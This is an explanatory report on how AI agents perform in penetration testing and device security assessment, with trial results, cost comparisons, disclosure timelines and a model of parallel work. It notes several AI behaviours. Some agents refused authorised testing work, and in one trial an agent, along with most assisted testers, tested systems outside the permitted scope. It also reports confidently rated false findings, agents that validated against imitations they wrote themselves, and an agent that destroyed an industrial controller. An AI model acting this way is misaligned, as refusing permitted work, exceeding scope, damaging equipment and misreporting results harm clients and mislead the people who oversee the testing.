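For a manufacturer or testing firm, the biggest gap in this evidence is the lack of an expert baseline. Apart from the five-hour exercise on the exoskeleton, no separate team is known to have assessed one of these devices for comparison, and the account of that exercise lacks the details needed to check it. The cases are strong evidence that agents can do useful work on real hardware with an expert's help, but much weaker evidence of how many expert hours that work saves.

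It may also become harder to find experts who work without AI to compare agents against. Trend Micro reports that most contestants at a 2026 hacking contest used AI agents to examine targets, find vulnerabilities and develop attacks, and only a few teams used no AI. The contest covered business software, not devices, but device testers can use many of the same tools. Future comparisons may have to measure how much an agent adds to the work of an expert who already uses AI.

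## How have agents done in trials alongside professional testers?

Two published trials have given agents the same task as experienced penetration testers, one on a university's live network and the other on a simulated company network. Neither was a device assessment, and nobody had to open a camera, extract its firmware or test its radio. Everyone worked over a network connection, so the results apply best to the part of a device test that examines network services and settings pages. They also show how often agents and people report flaws that turn out not to be real.

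### Ten professionals on a university network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) compared ten security professionals with ARTEMIS, an agent system they had built, and with several existing agents. The results first came out in December 2025. They tested a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines, mostly Unix-type computers but also IoT devices and other embedded systems. The professionals and agents used the same kind of prepared virtual machine and had a student's account and access to the private parts of the network.

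The professionals had about ten hours of working time within four days. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only what it reported in the first ten. Since the time was fixed, the trial compares what each participant found and gives no speed-up ratio.

Each valid finding earned 1 to 8 points for severity, plus points for how hard the flaw was to find and exploit. A participant who showed that a flaw existed but didn't exploit it got a small deduction instead of the exploitation points. The researchers deliberately rewarded difficult flaws, which they say departs from normal testing practice, where easily exploited flaws take priority.

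ARTEMIS ran in two versions, one using only OpenAI's GPT-5 and the other using a mix of models from three companies. The table shows the four highest scores and the other agents that found anything.

| Rank | Participant | Reports | Valid | Severity points | Difficulty points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Professional P1 | 13 | 13 | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 9 | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
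| 3 | Professional P2 | 8 | 8 | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| 4 | Professional P4 | 13 | 13 | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
| 14 | CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 13 | 10.6 | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |

The paper counts six existing agents, counting CyAgent twice because it ran with two models. The three missing from the table found nothing because Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task and Incalmo got stuck while surveying the network.

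ARTEMIS's second place doesn't depend much on the unusual scoring. On severity points alone, the mixed version would still have come second, this time behind P4. On difficulty points or the number of valid findings, it would have come third.

The paper's appendix gives a better reason for caution. The researchers compared ARTEMIS with P2's work on this network and then designed a new version of the system. They don't say whether the new version is the one that placed second. If it is, its design drew on a competitor's approach to the same target, an advantage none of the professionals had.

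### False reports and graphical interfaces

The researchers rejected seven of the 22 reports from the two ARTEMIS versions as wrong or duplicate, compared with two of the 71 from the professionals. They accepted 82% of the mixed version's reports, 55% of the GPT-5 version's and 97% of the professionals' combined reports. The ARTEMIS errors got past a separate agent that tries to reproduce each finding before submission. The mixed version had rated its two false findings high and critical, so a client would probably have looked at them first.

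Some of the errors came from working without a browser window. Because the server replied normally, ARTEMIS once reported that a default password had worked. The server had only sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have noticed immediately.

Eight of the ten professionals discovered that anyone could take control of a Windows computer through a small remote-control device's web page. ARTEMIS found the device but missed this serious flaw because it struggled with the graphical interface. It reported minor configuration faults and moved on. The same could easily happen with a connected device's settings page. But working through text helped ARTEMIS elsewhere. According to Lin and colleagues, both versions broke into an old server-management controller that the professionals had abandoned because modern browsers would not open its page.

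The researchers later tested whether ARTEMIS could find four flaws that it had missed. They gave it up to two hours at each of five levels of hints, and it found every flaw at least once. When the hints gave only a machine's address or general information about it, ARTEMIS usually reported a lesser flaw instead. The researchers concluded that it was better at exploiting flaws than at noticing where to look.

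A few of the findings belong in a device assessment. The mixed version reported that a smart-lighting hub and an environmental monitor disclosed their configuration without requiring a login. No professional reported either flaw, though the researchers rated both as low severity. Several critical findings from both people and agents involved default passwords on server-management controllers, which are small embedded computers, but finding these passwords requires no firmware analysis.

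### Following several leads at once

ARTEMIS has a supervising agent that keeps a task list and assigns work. When a scan turned up something interesting, the supervisor started another agent to investigate it while the scan continued. The supervisor ran about three of these agents at once on average, and eight at most.

Lin and colleagues present this as an advantage over people, who generally have to follow leads one at a time. P2, for example, noted a vulnerable directory server (a machine that holds user records) early on but never went back to it, whereas ARTEMIS immediately investigated a similar early lead.

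Jones (2025), in *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals*, also credits parallel work with keeping ARTEMIS going. Only one professional was still submitting vulnerabilities after eight hours, and only ARTEMIS was after eight and a half. Codex stopped after 17 minutes. Gray Swan, which sells security testing for AI systems, published the article on its website.

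However, ARTEMIS also summarised its progress, cleared its memory and started again whenever it decided that it had finished. That probably explains how it kept working for so long better than the number of agents does. The researchers did not run ARTEMIS with one agent at a time, so it is unclear how many of the nine valid findings depended on parallel work. Parallel work may even have made ARTEMIS more likely to submit a minor flaw and leave a machine too early, whereas the best professionals tended to stay and look for more.

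Performance clearly depended on more than the model. With the same GPT-5 model, ARTEMIS scored 53.2 points on the live network and CyAgent scored 19.4. On a set of competition puzzles, they solved 48.6% and 45.9% respectively, a difference the researchers attributed to chance. Planning and delegation seem to help in exploring a large target, but hardly at all on a single puzzle.

### Was ARTEMIS cheaper than a tester?

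According to the paper's summary, "certain ARTEMIS variants" cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. The $18 version came seventh, and just over half of its reports were valid. The version that came second cost $59 an hour.

Both agent figures cover only model fees. The human figure is based on the average American penetration tester's salary of about $125,000 and leaves out the employer's other costs. A testing firm would charge more. The study paid each professional a flat $2,000, or about $200 an hour for ten hours.

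Cost per valid report is a more useful comparison, and the study's figures allow a rough calculation. At $60 an hour and ten hours each, the professionals would have cost $6,000 for 69 valid reports:

| | Cost per valid report |
|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | $30 |
| P1 or P4 (13 valid reports each) | $46 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | $66 |
| Average of the ten professionals | $87 |

These figures exclude the cost of supervision. A member of the research team watched the agents at all times, ready to stop them, and someone from the university's IT department monitored the network. One full-time observer at $60 an hour would raise the cost of each ARTEMIS version to about $130 per valid report, well above the professionals' average. The observers were students, who would cost less, and one person could perhaps watch several agents. Even so, most of the saving depends on how closely people have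 to watch the agents.

### Forty testers, with and without an assistant

In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (November 2026) reported a controlled trial of what an AI assistant adds to a human tester's work. They matched 40 people with penetration-testing experience into 20 pairs by background. One member of each pair, chosen at random, could use the assistant, and the other could not use any language model. The assistant was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash model.

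Every participant had eight hours and a separate copy of the same simulated company network. They started with one address and a list of the networks they were allowed to test. Only the outer zone was reachable from outside, so testers had to break into something there and use it to reach the office, operations and core networks.

The researchers divided the reports into individual findings and checked each against the recorded evidence. Two experts rated severity independently, a third helped settle disagreements, and each finding received 1 to 8 points.

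| | With assistant (20 people) | Without (20 people) | Agent alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 | – |
| Average findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Reached an internal machine | 13 people | 3 people | No |
| Tested something out of scope | 15 people | 2 people | Yes |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the assisted tester scored higher and had more findings. High and critical findings accounted for 78% of the difference in average score.

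The assistant mainly affected whether testers got into the internal networks. Those who got in had findings on about eight machines each, with or without the assistant. The highest individual score was 158, from a tester without the assistant, while the best assisted tester scored 135. The unassisted group also made 16 findings that no assisted tester made, including ten rated high and one rated critical.

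Assisted testers gave the reviewers more findings to check, but most were sound. The experts accepted about 74% of the assisted group's 411 candidate findings and about 81% of the other group's 139. Some of the rejected candidates repeated or overlapped with other findings. The difference in acceptance rates is much smaller than the gap between ARTEMIS and the professionals, perhaps because people read the assistant's reports before submitting them.

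Each participant received 1,000 yuan (about $150). Model fees for the assistant came to about 5% of that, or roughly $7.50 per person, which is less than a dollar an hour. The assistant cost far less than either version of ARTEMIS, although the time experts spend checking additional findings would add to the cost.

### Did skill make a difference?

Yu and colleagues matched the pairs by experience, using four levels. Three pairs were at the highest level, ten at the second-highest, six at the third and one at the lowest. The published results compare the assisted and unassisted groups only as a whole, so they don't show whether beginners or experts gained more. Even with results for each level, three pairs of highly experienced testers would be too few to settle the question.

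The evidence from reverse engineering is better. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, 2026) reports an experiment with 24 novices and 24 experts. With help from language models, novices understood programs twice as fast, which brought them to the experts' level. The experts gained almost nothing. Participants mostly asked a model questions, and an agent that does the work itself might help experts more. Still, the result suggests that an average gain may not apply to a firm's best specialists.

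How people used the assistant may matter as much as how experienced they were. Two of Yu's participants each used roughly 500 million tokens of model input and output, but one intervened 14 times and scored 12, while the other intervened 83 times and scored 135. Across the group, people who intervened more tended to score higher. This doesn't prove that intervening raised their scores, since a tester who is making progress also has more decisions to make.

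### Why one agent did well and the other got stuck

The two trials differed more in how much access the agents gained than in how well they scored. ARTEMIS outscored nine of ten professionals, and the agent working alone in the later trial scored above the average of both groups. However, ARTEMIS gained administrator access to several machines, while the other agent never gained a foothold on an internal host.

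The layout of the networks probably explains much of this. ARTEMIS could reach all 12 parts of the university network from the start, so if one machine was secure, it could try thousands of others. Yu's agent had to get through the outer zone first. It kept working on one web application and collected valid findings there, but never got past that zone. Twelve of the 13 assisted testers who reached the internal networks got in through a different application. One of them had started on the same application as Yu's agent and told the assistant to switch when progress stalled.

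A connected device is closer to the second layout. A camera, for example, exposes only a few services, and a tester without the firmware has to get past one of them to see what lies behind it. An agent that is good at finding weak machines among thousands may have much less of an advantage on such a device.

The agents also differed. ARTEMIS was a specialised system running on models from 2025, while Yu's team used a general coding tool with a newer model, chosen partly because it rarely refused authorised security work. In the earlier trial, Claude Code running on Claude Sonnet 4 refused the task and scored nothing, while the same tool with DeepSeek's model made 22 valid findings. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026), which compares two generations of a penetration-testing system called PentestGPT, notes that a comparison can describe a difference in capability but not its cause when both the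 model and the system change. The same limit applies to these two trials, which also had different targets.

Differences in scoring explain less, since both trials gave the same points for each level of severity and ARTEMIS would have come second without the extra points for difficulty. However, neither score directly rewarded getting deeper into a network, so an agent could score well without it. The professionals' experience also differed. Most of Lin's held advanced certificates or had found serious flaws in widely used software, while Yu's team recruited publicly and accepted a wider range of experience.

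### How much weight can the trials bear?

Ten professionals are too few for a reliable ranking, and Lin and colleagues say their sample was too small for statistical tests. ARTEMIS, in second place, finished about five points ahead of P2, in third. That is less than the score for one critical finding, so another run or another ten professionals could easily have reversed their order.

The comparison between Yu's two groups is much stronger. If the assistant made no difference, a result as lopsided as 18 pairs out of 20 would occur by chance about once in 2,500 trials. But the comparison doesn't cover the agent working alone, which ran only once. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* used a better design for that purpose, running each of its models 100 times against one unchanged target to measure the variation.

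Results from a 24-hour university cybersecurity competition offer some support for ARTEMIS's high placing. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) tested 12 combinations of agent and model on 17 new challenges during the event. The best combination would have come second, in about a fifth of the human teams' total running time and for $96.32 in fees. However, most of the people surveyed were undergraduates, and choosing the best of 12 combinations afterwards favours the agents.

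Both trials were also shorter than most real penetration tests, which Lin and colleagues say take one to two weeks. Their trial gave testers ten hours, and Yu's gave them eight. It isn't clear whether the short trials favoured the agents or the people. Some of the 17 unassisted testers who never reached Yu's internal networks might have done so with a week or two, but ARTEMIS could also have worked through the nights.

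Every participant knew they were in a study and that researchers were recording their screens. This may have made people more careful, and could partly explain why only two of the 20 unassisted testers went out of scope. Lin's team also asked professionals to write down their reasoning as they worked, which takes time. In both trials, participants were paid the same however much they found, so they were under less pressure than in an ordinary paid job. The university's IT staff also knew about the test and approved suspicious activity that they would normally have blocked, so that trial doesn't show whether people or agents would have done better against an active defence.

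### What would a trial on physical devices need?

Nobody appears to have published a trial of agents alongside professional testers on physical devices. The nearest attempt is the five-hour human-led assessment of the exoskeleton that Alias Robotics tested. The experiments planned in *ALIoTh* will measure times, success rates and model use, but will have no human group for comparison.

The published trial closest to firmware work did not use a device. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave nine models two small compiled programs that 48 people had already analysed in an earlier study. They scored each written explanation out of seven. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 scored within one point of the ten best people on both programs, taking about 11 minutes on average. The people took 75 minutes on one program and 47 on the other, so the agents were 7.2 and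 4.2 times faster.

Those ratios are more believable than most because people and agents were given the same programs and scored the same way. The ten people were also hard to match, because the researchers selected them for how much they understood per minute. But the task was only to read and understand a small program. Larger programs may be harder for these agents, which tend to collect a lot of code and keep it all in memory. The task also left out finding the right program in a firmware image and checking results on hardware.

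Yu's design would be a good starting point for a device trial. Matched testers would assess the same product with and without an agent, and the agent would also work alone repeatedly. Each participant would need identical units with the same firmware version, and spares. Giving 40 people three cameras each would cost less than €2,400 at the TP-Link camera's price. The same number of controllers, at an assumed €3,000 each, would cost €360,000, before counting repeated runs by the agent alone. This cost may be one reason researchers prefer simulated networks.

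The agent would also need someone to connect cables, press buttons and restart crashed devices. The rules would have to limit that person to carrying out requests, since even a casual remark from an expert could give the agent a useful hint. The agent's person-hours would include this helper's time, as well as the time spent watching the agent and checking its findings.

To measure recall, the organisers would have to plant unpublished flaws or use ones that the manufacturer has found but not yet announced. Reviewers should judge the findings without knowing who made them, as the maintainers did for MJOLNIR. They should also score what each participant tested and found sound, which neither trial did.

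Twenty pairs would be enough to detect a large effect. If the group with agents did better in 15 of them, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time. With ten pairs, the group would have to do better in nine. But a clear result on one camera would apply only to similar products, so the organisers would have to repeat the trial on a microcontroller device and an industrial controller before drawing conclusions about connected devices in general.

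## What work is still left to people?

In firmware research by Bajaj and colleagues at Arizona State University, agents read the code, suggested where flaws might be and planned how to check. People required the checks, bought equipment and handled the devices. The researchers used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on small pieces of commercial firmware, and the flaws are still being disclosed privately. They explain unusually well how agents fail on devices and how people respond.

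### Why false findings look convincing

An agent made a plausible mistake when it reported a Bluetooth encryption flaw that it later withdrew. A Bluetooth device can derive its encryption keys from two stored root values, and the agent found code that set both to zero. If every unit used zeros, an outsider might work out the keys. A programmer had also written in a code comment that the zeros were there to silence a warning and still needed proper handling.

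The agent had read those lines correctly but had not established that the device ever used them. Only the unencrypted radio traffic exposed the mistake. A reviewer who saw only the written report would have struggled to spot the error, because the quoted code exists.

Even after the finding is withdrawn, somebody who knows what the product is for has to judge whether the missing encryption is itself a flaw. It may be a worse problem than weak keys, depending on whether the device broadcasts the room temperature or a command to unlock a door. Bajaj and colleagues don't discuss whether they counted it as a flaw.

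The group's work on web applications shows that a reported vulnerability can be false even when its demonstration works. Agents reported more than 200 vulnerabilities in about 25 applications and demonstrated each on a local copy. Other agents then sorted the reports, leaving about half for people to check by hand. Many of those were false. In one case, an automated job could expose a company's cloud passwords, but only a developer who already had access to the company's code could start it. In another, an agent reported that one user could see another's data, but the application was meant to let both see it.

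An agent testing a camera could make a similar mistake. It might report a service that accepts commands without a password as a vulnerability, even though the service runs only in a test mode that the factory switches off before shipping.

In the group's work on Windows drivers, most of the agents' candidate findings were false. In some cases, the agent had overlooked a length check in another part of the program. The researchers removed many of the false findings without running the driver, using a tool that works out mathematically which paths through a program are possible. People still had to sort through the rest. Agents also made fewer false reports when the decompiler correctly recovered the type of data each part of the program handled. Firmware testers could use both methods, though neither would show what a device sends over the air.

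### Why asking for flaws directly works badly

When asked directly to find flaws, the agent guessed. It did better when it started from the open-source projects that the firmware probably contained. Manufacturers often ship an old copy of such a project without its later security fixes, so the public record of past flaws gives the agent specific things to look for. The public source code also includes names and comments that are missing from the compiled copy.

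The agent then had to trace each suspected flaw back to the firmware and check that the device could actually reach the code. The Bluetooth report apparently passed this check, which is why the researchers also needed the validation loop. In the loop, the agent has to propose a concrete test that could prove it wrong, a safeguard missing from a direct request for flaws. For example, a claim that blank keys were protecting the traffic would be wrong if the captured traffic were unencrypted.

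Bajaj and colleagues don't report how much of the improvement came from the open-source starting point and how much from the loop. That starting point isn't available for a manufacturer's own code, which has no public version to compare it with. The new flaws may be in that code, such as a camera's settings page or pairing process.

### Handling the hardware

The agent asked for a Bluetooth sniffer and for help handling the devices, and it paused for assistance when it got stuck. It chose the sniffer based on the available resources and the software support for each model.

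An agent's requests for equipment or physical work may take little of a person's time but can delay the project considerably. If a sniffer takes ten minutes to order and three days to arrive, the project may lose three days. A laboratory can automate some of the physical work, such as by installing a power switch that lets the agent restart a crashed camera. Opening the case and attaching wires to the circuit board are much harder to automate.

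Emulation avoids some of the physical handling of devices, and Bajaj and colleagues consider it a promising task for agents. It works best for network services, where most of FirmAgent's tests later worked unchanged on physical devices.

Emulation is a weaker substitute for the real device when the question is how the hardware behaves. An emulator without a faithful copy of the Bluetooth chip cannot show what the chip would transmit. To get firmware to start, an analyst or agent may skip a hardware check or invent a missing setting, which can activate code that the real product never runs. The agent could then confirm a flaw under emulation that no customer's device has. Someone has to decide which findings are safe to accept from an emulator and which need the real device.

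### Choosing where to look and noticing a wrong turn

People set the direction in most of the Arizona State projects. For Windows drivers, the researchers told the agents which parts of the program and which kinds of flaw to focus on. For Apple's operating system kernel, they listed modules and types of flaw and had the agents work through the combinations. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* describes a simpler approach, in which a script pointed the agent to each source file in the Linux kernel in turn.

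When source code is available and models are cheap, exhaustive searching can replace much of an expert's judgement about where to look. Exhaustive searching is less practical on a device. If 50 suspected flaws each take an hour to test on the only available camera, somebody has to choose which to test first. An agent also cannot give itself permission to test a cloud server that holds other customers' video.

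The agents in this study also lacked the ability to recognise a dead end early. In the group's Linux work, an agent diagnosed a difficult timing flaw in several hours without manual effort. It then spent two days failing to get past a kernel protection, until a human expert bypassed it using an unrelated part of the system. According to Bajaj and colleagues, the agent learned that a technique was unsuitable only by trying it, while a trained expert could rule it out beforehand.

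Two days of failed attempts on a simulated computer cost only some model fees, but on hardware they can destroy the device, as when Forescout's agent ruined an industrial controller. The agent that Claroty's researcher redirected was just as confident in its mistake.

Other mistakes never appear in the final report. Bajaj and colleagues note that an agent may identify ten possible flaws and drop some without testing them, perhaps because it relied on an outdated document or lost track of earlier work. One of those dropped could be the most serious flaw in the product. The researchers want tools that let people inspect these decisions. Until such tools exist, a specialist must read an agent's logs to find out what it skipped, and few studies count the time this takes.

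### After the finding: disclosure and repair

Confirming a flaw starts a longer process. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (30 November 2026) describes a case in which AI did much of the early work, but the fix may still take months to reach the affected machines.

In early September, an unreleased Anthropic model found a flaw in EDK II, open-source code that most hardware makers use to build the firmware that starts a computer. The model found it by reading the code for loading an operating system over a network. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware*, reports that maintainers had revised this code four times since 2008, auditors had reviewed it and fuzzing projects had targeted it. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) adds that the model also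 wrote a fix, tests for it, versions for older releases and rules for detecting attacks. Anthropic's researchers verified this work before the fix went to the maintainers.

TianoCore, the project that maintains EDK II, refined the fix and added it to the source code on 15 October, about six weeks after the model found the flaw. Before the fix can protect a server, firmware suppliers and server makers have to add it to their own versions, test it on each server model and release an update. Data centre staff then have to schedule restarts of machines that are supposed to stay on. AIAIAI.FYI's *Google and Anthropic AI models find 18-year-old EDK II flaw* (2026) reports that HPE's corrected firmware is dated 11 to 13 November, four weeks after the source fix.

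Even installing an available update can take considerable work. Hosts of a podcast by Eclypsium, a firmware security company, point out that manufacturers bundle many changes into one update. A customer may have to accept a large upgrade to fix a few flaws, then check that it hasn't altered settings or broken compatibility with other equipment.

People also have to judge severity at this stage. TianoCore rated the flaw 9.5 out of 10, but an attacker can use it only from the local network and only while a machine is starting over that network. A company that never starts its servers this way can reasonably update something else first, while a data centre that does so every day has much more reason to hurry.

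The affected code belonged to a package that had lacked a designated maintainer since mid-2023. TianoCore had ranked it in February as its most urgent unmaintained package. An AI model can draft a patch for such code, but somebody still has to accept responsibility for it. Otherwise, work on reported problems can stall. In *CVE-2024-13745, EDK II*, Suhanov (2026) describes privately reporting several other problems in EDK II in December 2024. The technical discussion ended within a month, and in May 2026, 17 months after the report, Suhanov knew of no fix.

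Keeping a flaw secret during repairs is also becoming riskier. Google's team found the same server flaw in May with a system built on its Gemini models, about four months before Anthropic did. Lbath and colleagues cite an older estimate that others independently rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held flaws each year. That estimate may be far too low if several companies run capable models over the same code. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed secrecy period ended. People have to decide whether to publish early and whom to warn first.

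Faster discovery has not sped up repair in general. In a sample of 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys and reports vulnerabilities, Lbath and colleagues found a median of 96 to 119 days from report to fix in every year from 2016 to 2026. This covers only flaws that manufacturers did fix. Many reports sent to outside maintainers in bulk remain unfixed:

| Programme | Reports | Fixed | Share |
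|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Project Zero, 2019 to 2021 | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| Google's Big Sleep agent | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| Patch the Planet | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| Anthropic, after review by an outside firm | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |

The last three programmes together had about 6,070 unfixed reports in November 2026. Anthropic's reviewed reports did five times as well as those it sent directly, which suggests that review helps maintainers. But the programmes differ in the software they cover, the severity of the flaws and how long maintainers have had to respond, so Lbath and colleagues don't attribute the gap to the reporting method.

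Connected devices are probably worse off than servers. A data centre has staff who follow security notices, while the owner of a camera may not know that an update exists, and the manufacturer may have stopped releasing updates.

### Have agents already replaced experts at finding and checking flaws?

Lbath and colleagues reach a much more favourable conclusion about discovering and validating vulnerabilities than the one in the firmware account. In their review of AI vulnerability research up to November 2026, they grade systems from A0, where AI contributes nothing, to A5, where it chooses its own targets and works on many of them over long periods. At A4, an agent completes the task on a given target without human intervention. They conclude that agents, including those using models anyone can download, have reached A4 with expert precision in both discovery and validation.

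There is strong evidence that a person no longer has to find a flaw or prove that it exists in ordinary software that an agent can run and test for itself. Outside firms confirmed 90.6% of 1,752 findings from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, many in code that experts and fuzzing tools had examined for years. A security firm confirmed 96% of the findings of Aikido Attack, a commercial agent. A system running on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a downloadable model, reached 94.5% on a company's production code.

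However, a person who checks the results afterwards doesn't lower a system's level, because Lbath and colleagues use that check to measure precision. People had to assess all 1,752 Mythos findings to learn that about 165 were wrong. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, found more than 500 new flaws in open-source code, and that an Anthropic employee or outside researcher validated each one. An agent can therefore work without help and still leave people with many hours of checking. In Forescout's study, validation took 80 of the 90 hours.

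The grades also leave out recall. That is sensible for comparing systems, but a manufacturer deciding whether to sell a camera needs some idea of what the assessment missed.

The review covers firmware, but its main examples of expert-level work involve Android apps and other software that needs no special hardware. Differences between the models also partly explain why the results differ from Arizona State's. Bajaj and colleagues note that theirs lacked the security specialisation of Mythos. A stronger model might have avoided the Bluetooth mistake, because the firmware's configuration showed that the code was inactive. But it would still have needed a radio receiver to find out what the device transmitted.

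### What would have to change for devices to follow?

Agents would first need a reliable way to test their ideas without human help. For network services, that could mean emulators that start most commercial firmware and record proof that the manufacturer's program ran. In nearly half the runs in *ReproBench*, agents instead tested an imitation they had written themselves. For radio and hardware tests, it would mean benches where agents can restart, restore and observe several units remotely. People would have to build and maintain these emulators and benches for each kind of device, but this doesn't require a scientific breakthrough.

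Manufacturers are in the best position to do this. They have the source code, factory settings, spare units and permission to test their own cloud services, and they can fix what the agents find. The public records analysed by Lbath and colleagues are consistent with this. The number of vulnerabilities that companies and projects published in their own software rose 2.8 times in 2026, compared with 1.6 times for those published by third parties. Chrome's developers fixed reports that credited an AI system in 16 to 26 days, much faster than manufacturers usually do. An outside testing firm with two cameras and no source code would benefit later, and probably less.

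Researchers would also have to show that agents are as precise as experts when testing physical products, and measure how many planted flaws they miss. High precision would let specialists check a sample of findings instead of every one. If agents missed many flaws, a manufacturer would still want a person to examine the parts where they reported nothing.

The repair stage needs different changes. Automatic updates help. In one study that Lbath and colleagues cite, half of the vulnerable computers had the fix after 27 days with silent updates, compared with 41 days when users installed them. Many embedded devices cannot update automatically, and an industrial controller may be unable to restart until the next planned shutdown. Governments advise isolating equipment that will never receive a fix from other systems, but Lbath and colleagues found no measurements of how well that works.

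## Can many agents assess several kinds of device at once?

A testing firm with a camera, a router, a smart lock and an industrial controller to assess could give each product to a different agent and run all four at the same time. Nobody appears to have measured how much time this saves compared with one agent assessing them in turn. Any estimate has to rely on simple arithmetic, studies of single devices, and experiments with groups of agents in other fields. The studies and experiments suggest that using several agents does save time, but that the speedup is much smaller than the number of agents.

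### The arithmetic of shared work

Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the most a job can speed up when several workers share part of it:

S(n) = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Here n is the number of agents working at once, and p is the fraction of the original time, between 0 and 1, spent on work they can divide among themselves. The remaining fraction, 1 − p, takes as long as before because that work has to happen in order or depends on a scarce resource. The speed-up, S(n), is the time the job takes with one agent divided by the time it takes with n.

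Suppose a job takes one agent an hour, and agents can share a fraction p of it. With n agents, the shared part takes p/n hours and the rest still takes 1 − p hours, for a total of (1 − p) + p/n hours. As n grows, p/n approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p). The job therefore can't become more than ten times as fast if agents can share 90% of it, or more than twice as fast if they can share 50%.

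Forescout's study of network software took about 10 hours of automated analysis and 80 hours of validation. If agents can share only the analysis, the fraction of the work that can be shared, p, is 10/90, or about 0.11. Ten agents would cut the total from 90 hours to 81, a speed-up of 1.11 times. Even if the analysis took no time, the 80 hours of validation would limit the speed-up to 1.125 times.

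This limit is too pessimistic because it assumes that nobody can divide the validation. The 312 candidate findings were mostly separate problems, so two teams could have taken half each and finished the project in 50 hours, and ten teams could have finished it in 18. According to Pogorelec, the system also did part of the validation. Extra agents might therefore have shortened some of it.

In another way, the law is too optimistic. It assumes that agents divide the work perfectly and spend no time coordinating, so the speed-up it predicts never falls when another agent joins.

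### An invented job with four platforms

Suppose the firm's four products are four different platforms (all numbers in this example are invented). Each needs four hours of desk analysis, which uses only files, then two hours of tests on the device and four hours of validation. One human tester does all the validation and starts after the agents finish. Ten agents on a platform can split its desk analysis perfectly, but they have to share one device.

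| Arrangement | Desk analysis | On the device | Validation | Total hours | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One platform after another | 16 | 8 | 16 | 40 | 1 |
| One agent per platform | 4 | 2 | 16 | 22 | 1.8 |
| Ten agents per platform | 0.4 | 2 | 16 | 18.4 | 2.2 |
| One agent per platform, two testers | 4 | 2 | 8 | 14 | 2.9 |
| Ten agents per platform, two testers | 0.4 | 2 | 8 | 10.4 | 3.8 |

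Going from one agent to four saves 18 hours. Adding another 36 agents saves only 3.6 more hours, because the device tests and validation take as long as before. A second tester saves eight hours, more than twice as much as the 36 agents. Better precision would also help, since halving validation time has the same effect as doubling the number of testers.

Saving 3.6 hours may not matter in practice. If the agents start when the tester goes home, they finish before morning whether the desk analysis takes four hours or 24 minutes, and the tester still needs two working days afterwards.

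The tester's time matters even more for a firm with a steady supply of products. If nobody had to restart the devices by hand, one agent running day and night could assess 28 platforms a week at six hours each. The tester can validate ten in a 40-hour week, so even a single agent would produce work faster than the tester could check it.

The example also assumes that ten agents report the same candidate findings as one. If they reported 50% more, validation would take 24 hours and the whole job 26.4 hours, which is longer than with one agent per platform. That could still be worthwhile if enough of the extra candidates were real.

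### What limits parallel work on devices?

Five limits keep part of the job from shrinking, and the evidence for them varies. In the table, "measured" means somebody counted the effect, "reported" means researchers described it from experience, and "inferred" means it follows from how devices and tests work but nobody has published a test of it.

| Limit | Basis |
|---|---|
| One unit can serve only one test at a time | Inferred, from reports that hardware is slow and scarce |
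| A test can change the device's state for the next test | Inferred, from reported crashes and one destroyed device |
| Preparation for one platform may not transfer to another | Reported |
| People form a queue for validation | Measured in one study of network software |
| Agents duplicate work or lose shared context | Measured in other fields; reported for firmware |

If ten agents each have a suspected flaw to test on the same camera, nine have to wait. Buying more cameras is a cheap fix, but buying more industrial controllers may not be. In the invented job, a second unit of every product would save only one hour. If the firmware runs in an emulator, each agent could have its own copy at almost no cost.

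Sharing a device can also spoil the results. One agent's test might change a password, fill the memory or stop a service, leaving the next agent to test a device that no longer behaves like the product. The second agent could report a flaw that the first one caused, or miss a flaw because the vulnerable service was no longer running. In an extreme case, Forescout's agent destroyed an industrial controller, so any other agent waiting to test it would have lost its target too.

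Restoring the device between tests avoids most of this, but adding agents does not make the resets faster. At six minutes per reset, 20 tests would add two hours, doubling the time on the device in the invented job. Testing one device can also affect the results for another. If an agent crashes a smart-home gateway, a second agent testing a lamp that depends on the gateway may conclude that the lamp is faulty.

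Preparation is probably the biggest obstacle to covering several platforms. In the experiment Kovacs describes, adapting an attack from one WAGO controller to a similar one took hours of work with a researcher's help. Moving from a Linux camera to a controller with no operating system is a much larger step.

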